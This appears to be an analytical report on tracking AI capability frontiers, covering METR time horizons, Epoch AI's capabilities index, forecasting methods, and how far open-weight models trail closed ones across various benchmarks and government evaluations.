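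*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

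This may mean that METR's plot understates the acceleration. In METR's original estimates, the frontier took 19 months to rise from GPT-4's five-minute horizon to 30 minutes with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all within the easy range. It then took only 13 months to rise through the harder range to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of almost five hours.

The doubling time is also a poor guide to work that is hard to score. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

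METR's measure and the ECI give similar rates of progress. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's page on the index. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

### Forecasting the next record

Other fields with long lists of records worked on this problem earlier. In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They tried to predict how far each game's record would fall over a period such as the next month. The obvious forecast, that the record won't change, is hard to beat because most months bring no new record.

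Erdil and Sevilla found that improvements followed a power law, with records continuing to fall but by ever smaller amounts. Their model estimated a separate rate of improvement for each game but also drew on data from other games, which helps when a game has had few records. On data not used to fit the model, its forecasts were clearly better than a forecast of no change. They were also better than those of the best moving average, chosen with hindsight, but that difference could have been due to chance.

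They then applied the method to machine-learning benchmarks, where it also beat a simple baseline. They concluded that sudden large improvements in machine learning were unlikely but could not be ruled out. Most of their evidence came from individual benchmarks and predates the widespread use of reasoning models, so it is a weak guide to how an index like the ECI will behave now.

Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the ECI, extended a straight line through the records. They estimated a rise of 0.55 units a year on their own scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year. The line reaches roughly 192 on the ECI by October 2028, which they translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

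They tested the method by making the forecast as if it were September 2024, a date they chose as the hardest case for the method. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year, as every later record went to a reasoning model. The 2025 forecast also looks low so far. A rise of thirteen points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 would have reached about 167 by mid-November 2026, seven points below Claude Fable 5.2's score.

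Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method would detect a change in the pace of progress. They simulated models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted two lines to the resulting frontier. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

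The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would raise the odds of one only about 2.6-fold. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

On the real data, the same method gave a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold increase in pace, just short of Ho and colleagues' twofold threshold. Epoch AI's later estimate closely matches this one, as expected when both use similar data and the same kind of fit. The comparison of eight curves on unseen data is better evidence that the acceleration was real.

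### A frontier based on training compute

A frontier plotted against time rises both because developers use more computation to train models and because they find better ways to use it. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) separates these two causes by plotting the frontier against the computation used in a model's initial training instead of the date.

For each amount of training computation, the method estimates a high percentile of models' benchmark scores, then fits an S-shaped curve that never falls as computation increases. This boundary shows roughly what score a well-made model can reach with that much computation.

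Models move to the right along the same curve if developers only spend more, but the curve itself moves up if their methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling* fitted the curve to earlier models and compared it with later ones. The curve stayed mostly stable across tasks, except in mathematical reasoning, where it kept rising with later models.

A stable boundary helps a team estimate what score it can reach with a given training budget. It is harder to apply to the leading closed models, because their developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. It also leaves out computation used after the initial training. Much of the progress in reasoning models has come from extra reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer, so a model can score far higher than others with the same initial training.

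### When an extrapolation works

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at a similar pace. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* accepted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and could not keep doing so once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the argument could still prove right.

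The shape of the curve matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. A straight line and an exponential can fit the same two years of records almost equally well but give very different forecasts for five years later. METR uses an exponential for time horizons because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a curve that eventually levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and small changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

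The forecast also depends on measurements and release practices staying comparable. If a developer keeps its best model private, the public frontier will fall below the forecast even if progress continues at the same pace. If developers start to release models twice as often, the frontier will rise in smaller steps and there will be more chances for a lucky record. A new set of tasks can also change the trend, as METR's did in January.

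A forecast's uncertainty should include more than the uncertainty in the slope. Epoch AI's intervals for the ECI combine 500 refits of the trend with the usual scatter of records around the line. These intervals apply to the next model that sets a record, so the frontier on a given day may be lower if no record has been set recently. They also assume that the trend stays linear.

Cotra's forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to judge an extrapolation early. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a horizon between about 15 and 40 hours. This looked much too low in March, but by November METR's longest horizon was 27 hours. However, METR measured that horizon on a new set of tasks.

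## Separate frontiers for open and closed models

Closed models have held the top ECI score since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a single frontier line over that period doesn't reflect any open-weight releases. Drawing separate lines for closed and open-weight models shows how the open ones have progressed. Whoever draws the chart then has to decide which models count as open and how to measure the gap between the lines.

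### What a single line hides

Let C(t) be the best score that any closed model had reached by date t, and O(t) the best score that any open-weight model had reached. If every eligible model belongs to one group or the other, the overall frontier is the higher of the two:

F(t) = max { C(t), O(t) }.

While closed models lead, F(t) equals C(t), and O(t) could be any lower number without changing the line.

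All eight ECI records from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro belong to closed models. The same table, which Epoch AI published with its May 2026 study of open and closed models, has three open-weight records from those months:

- DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025, 146.46
- Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026, 148.22
- Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026, 151.60

The Kimi models come from Moonshot, a Chinese company. When GPT-5 came out, the best open-weight model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with a score of 145.81. The open frontier then rose by 5.8 points while the closed frontier rose by 9.4, and the overall line doesn't show the open frontier's rise.

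Open models can lead on narrower leaderboards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which counts Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an open model, reports that K3 entered Arena's front-end coding ranking in first place. While an open model leads, a single frontier line doesn't show what closed developers achieve below it.

Pooling open and closed models can also hide differences in how markets react to them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines long-term US government bond yields around 47 model releases, 24 closed and 23 open. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open release. With all the releases pooled, the change was close to zero, which would suggest that bond markets ignored AI releases. The sample is small, and in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish the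 rise around open releases from the existing trend.

Tracking open and closed models separately produces more records by chance. If models were not improving at all, dividing 100 of them into two groups of 50 would raise the expected number of records from 5.2 to about 9.0, because each group has its own first record and its own later records set by luck. If the groups differ in size, the winner's curse also inflates the top score more in the larger group. On a 200-question test, the best of 100 models would appear to lead the best of ten equally good models by about three points if their errors were independent.

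### Which question each line answers

The overall frontier shows the best performance of any model, open or closed. This line is the relevant one for a buyer who doesn't care how a model is delivered, since hosting companies rent out open-weight models too. The closed frontier shows the best performance among models whose weights are private, and it is mainly useful for comparison with the open frontier.

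The open line shows what people can run without the developer's permission, so it matters to security teams. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards with further training. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside service needs the open line too.

Some models that anyone can download are far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K2, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, has about a trillion parameters. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. A chart for someone with one graphics processor would need a third line, below the usual two for open and closed models.

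### The score gap and the two lags

The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines on one date:

score gap = C(t) − O(t).

The gap between the closed and open frontiers, C(t) − O(t), is measured in the leaderboard's own points, so a gap of eight ECI points can't be compared with a gap of eight points on another index. Some analysts instead subtract the open frontier from the overall frontier, F(t) − O(t). Both methods give the same result while closed models lead. If an open-weight model took the lead, C(t) − O(t) would become negative, while F(t) − O(t) would be zero.

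A lag is a horizontal distance, in days or months. The backward-looking lag is the time since closed models first reached today's best open score:

backward-looking lag = t − (first date on which C was at least O(t)).

The forward-looking lag is the time until open-weight models reach today's best closed score:

forward-looking lag = (first date on which O is at least C(t)) − t.

Kimi K2.6, for example, had the best score of any open-weight model on 28 May 2026, at 151.60. The first closed model to score at least that much was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45 on 18 November 2025. Until then, the best closed score was GPT-5 Pro's 150.21, which is 1.39 points below Kimi K2.6's. The backward-looking lag was therefore 153 days when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and 191 days on 28 May. The score gap on 28 May was 159.35 − 151.60 = 7.75 points.

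Kimi K2.6 still scored almost two points below Gemini 3 Pro. The closed frontier had jumped from 150.21 to 153.45 in one day, and Kimi K2.6's score falls between those values. The latest closed record it had beaten was GPT-5 Pro's, from 7 October. Counting from that date gives a lag of 233 days instead of 191, so anyone publishing a lag should specify its start date.

Because the closed line rises in steps, a small change in the open score can move the lag by weeks or not at all. If a revision lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 1.4 points, GPT-5 Pro would become the first closed model to match it, and the lag on 28 May would grow to 233 days. Raising the score by 1.9 points would put Kimi K2.6 above Gemini 3 Pro and cut the lag to 168 days. Both revised scores would be well inside Kimi K2.6's published interval of 148.44 to 159.28.

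Unscored closed models can only make the true lag longer than the measured one. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for example, was released on 1 August 2025 but has no score. If it would have scored 151.60 or more, closed models reached Kimi K2.6's level three and a half months earlier than the chart shows.

The forward-looking lag is closer to what many people want to know, which is how long today's best closed capabilities will stay out of reach of people who need open weights. Nobody can measure it until the open models arrive. These are the waits for some of the closed records in the May table:

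| Closed record | Score | Date | First open-weight match | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.83 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3 (July version) | 220 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.07 | 25 Mar 2025 | Qwen3 (July version) | 122 days |
| o3 | 147.27 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |
| o3-pro | 148.13 | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | 7 Oct 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 195 days |
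| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 18 Nov 2025 | none by 28 May 2026 | over 191 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 23 Apr 2026 | none by 28 May 2026 | over 35 days |

The six completed waits average 218 days, but this is a poor forecast for GPT-5.5 Pro. One open-weight release often ends several waits at once, so the table contains only three independent arrivals. Leaving out the unfinished waits also tends to make the average too low, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Statisticians call this censoring and have methods that include the unfinished waits.

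### How the score gap and the lag differ

If the closed frontier rose at a steady pace, the backward-looking lag would equal the score gap divided by that pace. At 14 ECI points a year, roughly the recent rate for reasoning models, an eight-point gap would mean a lag of about seven months.

Open-weight models can be catching up by one measure and not the other, because closed models don't improve at a steady pace. On 26 January 2026, the day before Kimi K2.5 came out, the score gap was 7.73 points and the backward-looking lag was 285 days. By 28 May, the lag had fallen by about three months, to 191 days, but the score gap was almost the same, at 7.75 points. Closed models had gained the more recent points faster, so a gap of the same size represented less time.

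Both readings are correct. The lag is more useful for planning, such as when a regulator wants to know how soon after a closed release to expect an open equivalent. The score gap is more useful for choosing between open and closed models now, although a buyer would still have to find out how much an eight-point difference matters for their work.

### What counts as open

The lines also depend on which models count as open. A model usually counts if anyone can download its weights. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a stricter standard for AI that covers code and training data as well as weights. Mozilla explained at the time that the standard does not require the full training dataset, because sharing one can be difficult.

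Even so, hardly any leading model qualifies. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the description of its training data that the definition requires. A chart that applied the definition strictly would exclude all sixteen.

Openness can also be a matter of degree. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores each model out of 18, with up to three points each for access to the weights, the licence on the weights, access to the training data, the licence on the data, disclosure of the training method, and the licence on the training code. It then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. A model with freely licensed weights and nothing else disclosed would earn six points, or 33. The top models, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Switzerland's Apertus, have 16 points, or 89. OpenAI's o3 has one point, or 6. The index gives more detail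 than two categories do, but a chart of the open and closed frontiers still needs a cut-off, and the lines depend on where it is set.

The download test is the right one for most readers of a frontier chart because it shows whether people can keep a model, modify it and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The stricter definition matters more to researchers who want to reproduce a model or find out what data it was trained on.

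#### Restricted licences

Some developers let anyone download the weights but limit what people may do with them. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports that the Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and requires products to display "Built with Llama". Epoch AI's table has separate labels for weights that are unrestricted, restricted, or open only to non-commercial users.

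Leaving out the restricted models would have lowered the open line in that table by 3.3 points in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B led with 129.05 and the best unrestricted model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, had 125.71. The difference lasted until September. The licence rule has made no difference since January 2025, because every model that set an open record from DeepSeek-R1 that month to Kimi K2.6 was unrestricted.

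A licence is also harder to check than a download link. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* summarises a survey in which about half of the models had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an approved licence, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that this doesn't mean they meet the definition of open-source AI.

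Whether to count models with restrictive licences depends on the reader. A company's lawyers would leave out any model the company isn't allowed to use. A security team would include them all, because licence terms do little to stop misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the models' licence prohibited.

#### Leaked weights

Meta announced the first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Björkegren recounts that somebody leaked them to the public on 3 March. Epoch AI's table labels LLaMA-65B as open for non-commercial use and dates it to February, before most people could get the weights.

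A security team would count the model as open from the day it leaked. On a chart limited to lawful releases, the model would never appear, and the open line would stay nearly six points lower until Meta released Llama 2 that July. The choice of whether to count leaked weights affects only a short stretch of the line, but it would matter a great deal if someone leaked the weights of a leading closed model today.

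#### Hosted-only versions

Several companies publish the weights of some models and keep others private. Alibaba has released many open-weight Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.08 at the end of March 2026, when the best open-weight model had 148.22. A chart that sorted models by company and counted Alibaba as open would have wrongly shown Qwen 3.6 Plus as the best open model.

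Meta had been the company most closely associated with open weights since 2023, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without them, as *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports. Leaderboards therefore have to classify each release, rather than each developer, as open or closed.

#### Weights promised but not yet released

A developer may launch a model as a service and promise to publish the weights later. Mozilla labels such models "Weights promised, not shipped" on its charts. Until the weights are out, the model is closed to anyone who needs to run it independently. If a chart counts it as open before then, it understates the model's lag behind closed models by the same number of days. If the developer never publishes the weights, the chart will have shown an open record that never existed.

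A model offered first as a service and later released with open weights needs two dates. It can join the closed pool on the day the service starts and the open pool on the day the weights come out. It should stay in the closed pool afterwards, because removing it could make the closed line fall. If it led the closed line before its weights came out, its lag would then be measured against its own earlier score and would equal the delay between the two dates.

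### How one label moves the line

Since only the best open-weight model determines O(t), the label on a single model can change the whole comparison. The table applies two hypothetical changes to the figures for 28 May 2026:

| Labels | Best open score | Score gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 151.60 | 7.75 | 191 days |
| Kimi K2.6 counted as closed | 148.22 | 11.13 | 294 days |
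| Muse Spark counted as open | 155.11 | 4.24 | 112 days |

Without Kimi K2.6, the open line falls to the score of Kimi K2.5, which closed models first reached with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. With Muse Spark included, the line rises to a level that closed models first reached in February 2026. One label changes the lag from under four months to almost ten, even though every score stays the same.

Other access labels matter less. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.94 on 7 April 2026, but the table doesn't list its access type. Counting it as open would have raised the open line by 1.72 points for 13 days, until Kimi K2.6 arrived. The lag between closed and open models would not have changed, because GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach both 148.22 and 149.94.

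Maintainers can limit the damage by publishing their rule and each model's label, and by checking the labels of the leading few models most carefully.

### Why the lag rises and falls like a saw-tooth

The backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops suddenly. Plotted over time, it looks like the edge of a saw. These are the figures for the first five months of 2026:

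| Date | Event | Score gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Jan | Last day of DeepSeek-V3.2's lead among open-weight models | 7.73 | 285 days |
| 27 Jan | Kimi K2.5 released | 5.97 | 173 days |
| 5 Feb | GPT-5.3 Codex released | 7.67 | 182 days |
| 19 Feb | Gemini 3.1 Pro released | 8.41 | 196 days |
| 5 Mar | GPT-5.4 Pro released | 9.51 | 210 days |
| 19 Apr | Last day of Kimi K2.5's lead among open-weight models | 9.51 | 255 days |
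| 20 Apr | Kimi K2.6 released | 6.13 | 153 days |
| 23 Apr | GPT-5.5 Pro released | 7.75 | 156 days |
| 28 May | End of Epoch AI's study period | 7.75 | 191 days |

New closed records widen the score gap but don't change the backward-looking lag, which counts the days since a closed model first passed the current best open score. If closed developers had released nothing after Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 would still have been 191 days behind on 28 May. A growing lag therefore shows only that no better open-weight model has appeared.

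The lag is therefore at a low point on the day an open-weight model is released, so quoting only release-day figures makes the lag look shorter than it usually is. If a model starts with a lag of a days and leads the open line for T days, the average lag over that time is about a + T/2. Kimi K2.5 started at 173 days and led for 83, so its average lag was about 214 days.

In a more recent example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to measure the lag between open and proprietary models. The lag runs from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. Counting to 3 December instead gives a lag of 93 days. Both figures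 are correct, and neither model's score changed between the two dates.

On the same day, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, a gap of 31 points on that index. These are not ECI points. The forward-looking lag, the time open-weight models would take to reach 368, was still unknown.

Raschka also splits the open-weight models by country. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Subtracting Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days puts the American leader 84 days, or about three months, behind the Chinese one. This gap measures how long closed models took to climb from Ergo's score to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. For a direct comparison, one would take the first Chinese open-weight model to score 323 and count the days from the release of its weights to the release of Ergo's. The result could be quite different.

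The score gap also narrows with open releases and widens with closed ones. Mozilla put the ECI gap at five points on 1 September 2026, compared with an average of eight in Epoch AI's study. Readers can't tell from a single date whether open-weight models were gaining ground or a strong one had just been released. Epoch AI's average is a better measure because it covers many days.

### Epoch AI's May 2026 study

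Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026, with an average score gap of eight points. The calculation for the lag works like this:

1. Take each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 in turn.
2. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
3. Go back along the overall frontier to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
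4. Count the days since that date.
5. Average the results over all the days.

Epoch AI calculates the score gap without a significance test, by subtracting the open frontier's score from the overall frontier's each day and averaging the differences. The average is eight points, with a 90% interval from seven to 11. Weighting each gap in the table above by the number of days it lasted gives 8.2 points, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

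The "not significantly better" criterion in step 3 has a large effect on the lag. Epoch AI applies it by resampling its benchmark scores many times and recalculating every model's ECI each time. The open-weight model counts as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the samples.

Epoch AI compares the two models within each sample, which cancels the error they share. This is better than checking whether their published intervals overlap.

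To illustrate how the test shortens the lag, suppose that the difference between two models' scores is normally distributed across samples, with a hypothetical standard deviation of two points. An open-weight model would then win at least 5% of the time if it was no more than about 3.3 points behind. Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60, would count as level with any leader scoring up to about 154.9. That includes Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro but not GPT-5.3 Codex, which took the lead on 5 February 2026, so the lag on 28 May would be 112 days instead of 191.

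Applying the same allowance on every day of the study gives an average of 115 days, just under four months. Epoch AI's test doesn't use a fixed allowance, because the uncertainty differs from one pair of models to another. Still, this average is close to Epoch AI's result, which suggests that an allowance of about this size explains it.

Under a strict comparison, the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the earlier leader's. Epoch AI says this would increase the average lag to six months, but calculating the backward-looking lag directly from the published table gives 213 days, or about seven months. The published description of the method doesn't explain the difference.

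The four-month figure is the shortest lag that the data does not clearly rule out, because every doubtful case counts as a tie. With noisier data, more cases would be doubtful and the lag would shrink. If the standard deviation in the invented example were four points instead of two, Kimi K2.6 would count as level with every leader before GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag on 28 May would be 35 days. Better measurement would then make open-weight models appear to fall behind.

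The opposite rule would count an open-weight model as having caught up only if it won at least 95% of the samples. With the original two-point standard deviation, Kimi K2.6 would need to be about 3.3 points ahead of an earlier leader. It would pass that test against o3-pro but not GPT-5, so the lag on 28 May would be 294 days. Depending on the rule, the same scores can therefore give a lag of anywhere from about four months to almost ten. The strict comparison gives just over six months, which is the better single estimate.

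## Why estimates of the open-model lag disagree

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from three months to about a year. Several come from two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied similar tests to a newer Chinese model. Epoch AI lists its estimates by date in *Open-weight models*, including Barry's estimate for cyber skills, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

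| Date | Source | Measure | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Epoch AI | Several benchmarks and training compute | Time since closed models reached the same level | About a year |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Average over time | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier US models | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | WeirdML's developers | 17 benchmarks | Wait between the first closed and first open model to reach a score | 8–10 months on private benchmarks, 4–6 on public ones |
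| July 2026 | CAISI | Similar benchmarks | GLM-5.2 against earlier US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Closest earlier closed model | 4–7 months |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | METR's time horizons | Simplified trend fit | 4.4 months |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly | Scores on one benchmark | About 7 months |
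| Oct 2026 | Barry | Cyber ECI | Time since the closed frontier stood at GLM-5.3's score | 6–7 months |

Estimates disagree partly because they define the lag differently. AISI and CAISI match an open-weight model with a closed one of similar ability and compare their release dates, which measures the lag at its lowest. Epoch AI's ECI figures average the lag over time. Its May 2026 estimate of four months also treats open models as having caught up when they are statistically tied with closed ones, and a strict comparison gives six to seven months.

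Even two estimates from the same index can be hard to compare. Epoch AI put the average score gap at 7 ECI points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026, but the scale had shifted in between. For example, o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 on the October scores but 2.7 points below on the May scores. The one-point increase is therefore weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

A lag measured in months depends on how fast closed models improve. Mozilla's fit has closed models' time horizons doubling every 5.5 months, so its 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If closed models' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, the same difference would be a lag of 2.9 months.

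### Waits on public and private benchmarks

The study by WeirdML's developers compares public and private benchmarks directly. Nine of its 17 benchmarks are public, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench. The eight private ones include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2, METR's time horizons and WeirdML itself. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI's collection. The method works like this:

1. Set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points.
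2. Find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each threshold.
3. Count the months between their release dates.
4. Plot that wait at the open-weight model's release date.
5. Draw a smoothed trend through the waits, with separate lines for public and private benchmarks.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Where these were the first closed and first open-weight models to reach a threshold, the lag was 4.3 months. A pair that appears at several thresholds on one benchmark counts only once.

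This produced about 110 waits. At the latest point on each trend, the wait was roughly 8–10 months for private benchmarks and 4–6 months for public ones. Both trends were lowest around R1's release in January 2025 and have risen since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the rise is real. But both groups test many of the same models, and one strong open release can end waits in both at once. So the 110 waits contain less information than 110 independent measurements would.

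Waits measured this way tend to be longer than an open-weight model's lag on its release day, because they include lower scores that the model passed easily. For example, with a threshold at every whole ECI point, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to reach both 150 and 151. It reached 150 points 256 days after GPT-5, the first model to do so, and 151 points 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, the first to reach that score. The average wait is about 205 days, although Kimi K2.6's lag on release was only 153 days.

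The study also relied on judgement, because few benchmarks have scores for every leading model, and a missing open-weight model can make the lag look longer than it was. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 reject thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result. They overruled it in several cases, always to accept a threshold it had rejected. An audit of the scores found only six benchmarks, three public and three private, on which a single independent evaluator had run every model in a comparable way. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores came from the companies that built the models.

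Limiting the open models to Chinese ones barely changed the results for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. This suggests that CAISI's figures, which compare American models with Chinese ones, are a reasonable substitute for a comparison of closed and open models in 2026.

### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

#### Faulty hosting

Faults at the companies that host open-weight models would lower those models' scores and make the lag look longer. This would mainly affect private benchmarks, whose owners often use such hosts to keep their questions secret.

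CAISI runs its tests without outside hosts. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The model still came out about eight months behind, so a long lag can appear without faulty hosting. But GPQA Diamond consists of short science questions, so this check could miss faults that appear only in long tasks.

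The setup of a test can affect scores even when the test has no errors. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

#### Leaked questions

Some private benchmark questions have reached AI developers, and the clearest cases would help closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and evaluators expose ARC-AGI questions to closed developers when they test models through those developers' services. If closed models benefited, they reached some thresholds too early, which makes the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it should. This could matter because two versions each of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI make up half of the private benchmarks.

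Contamination can't easily explain the gap CAISI found on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built and considers uncontaminated. Models have to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6.

#### More closed models tested

Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the winner's curse tends to make the closed frontier look further ahead. The effect on the lag is small if scores are rising quickly. On Epoch AI's furniture benchmark, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month. At that pace, a closed score that was two points too high would make closed models appear to reach a threshold less than two weeks early.

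Public benchmarks have the same bias, so it would explain the difference between the two groups only if private benchmarks left out more of the open-weight models or had noisier scores.

#### Training towards public tests

The best-supported explanation is that open-weight developers train more heavily towards well-known public tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI had committed to before seeing the results, it was level with GPT-5, from about eight months earlier. These are some of CAISI's scores:

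| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
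| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro is within five points of Claude Opus 4.6, or ahead of it, on four of the five public tests. It is 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions are not public. GLM-5.2 shows a similar contrast. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

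Other features of the tests could produce the same pattern. The hacking test is public, yet V4 Pro is 14 points behind on it. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. On the science and mathematics tests where V4 Pro does best, scores are already close to the maximum, which leaves little room for any model to pull ahead.

The two software tests come closest to a fair comparison because they cover the same field. V4 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and 16 on the private one. But the gap between two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, is also smaller on the public test. GPT-5.5 leads by two points there and by 18 on the private test. V4 Pro's smaller deficit on the public test therefore doesn't prove that it was specially prepared for that test.

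WeirdML's developers grouped their benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so we can't tell from their data whether open models struggled with reasoning tasks or with the lack of public questions.

Developers can also prepare for a test without seeing its questions. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that developers train models by trial and error in practice environments, which can closely imitate a popular benchmark. Leading American labs pay very high prices for new environments, and other labs buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects open models to struggle more with specialised work such as accounting and law, where the training data is harder to get.

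Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American labs do, but rejects the idea that overfitting explains all their success. CAISI's results support this view, because a model that had only learned to pass popular tests would not have matched GPT-5 on a broad set of benchmarks chosen by someone else.

### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

In one of its two tests of cyber skills, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks include finding software flaws, breaking encryption and working out how a program functions. Some suit technical people with little security experience, while eight require experts with ten years or more.

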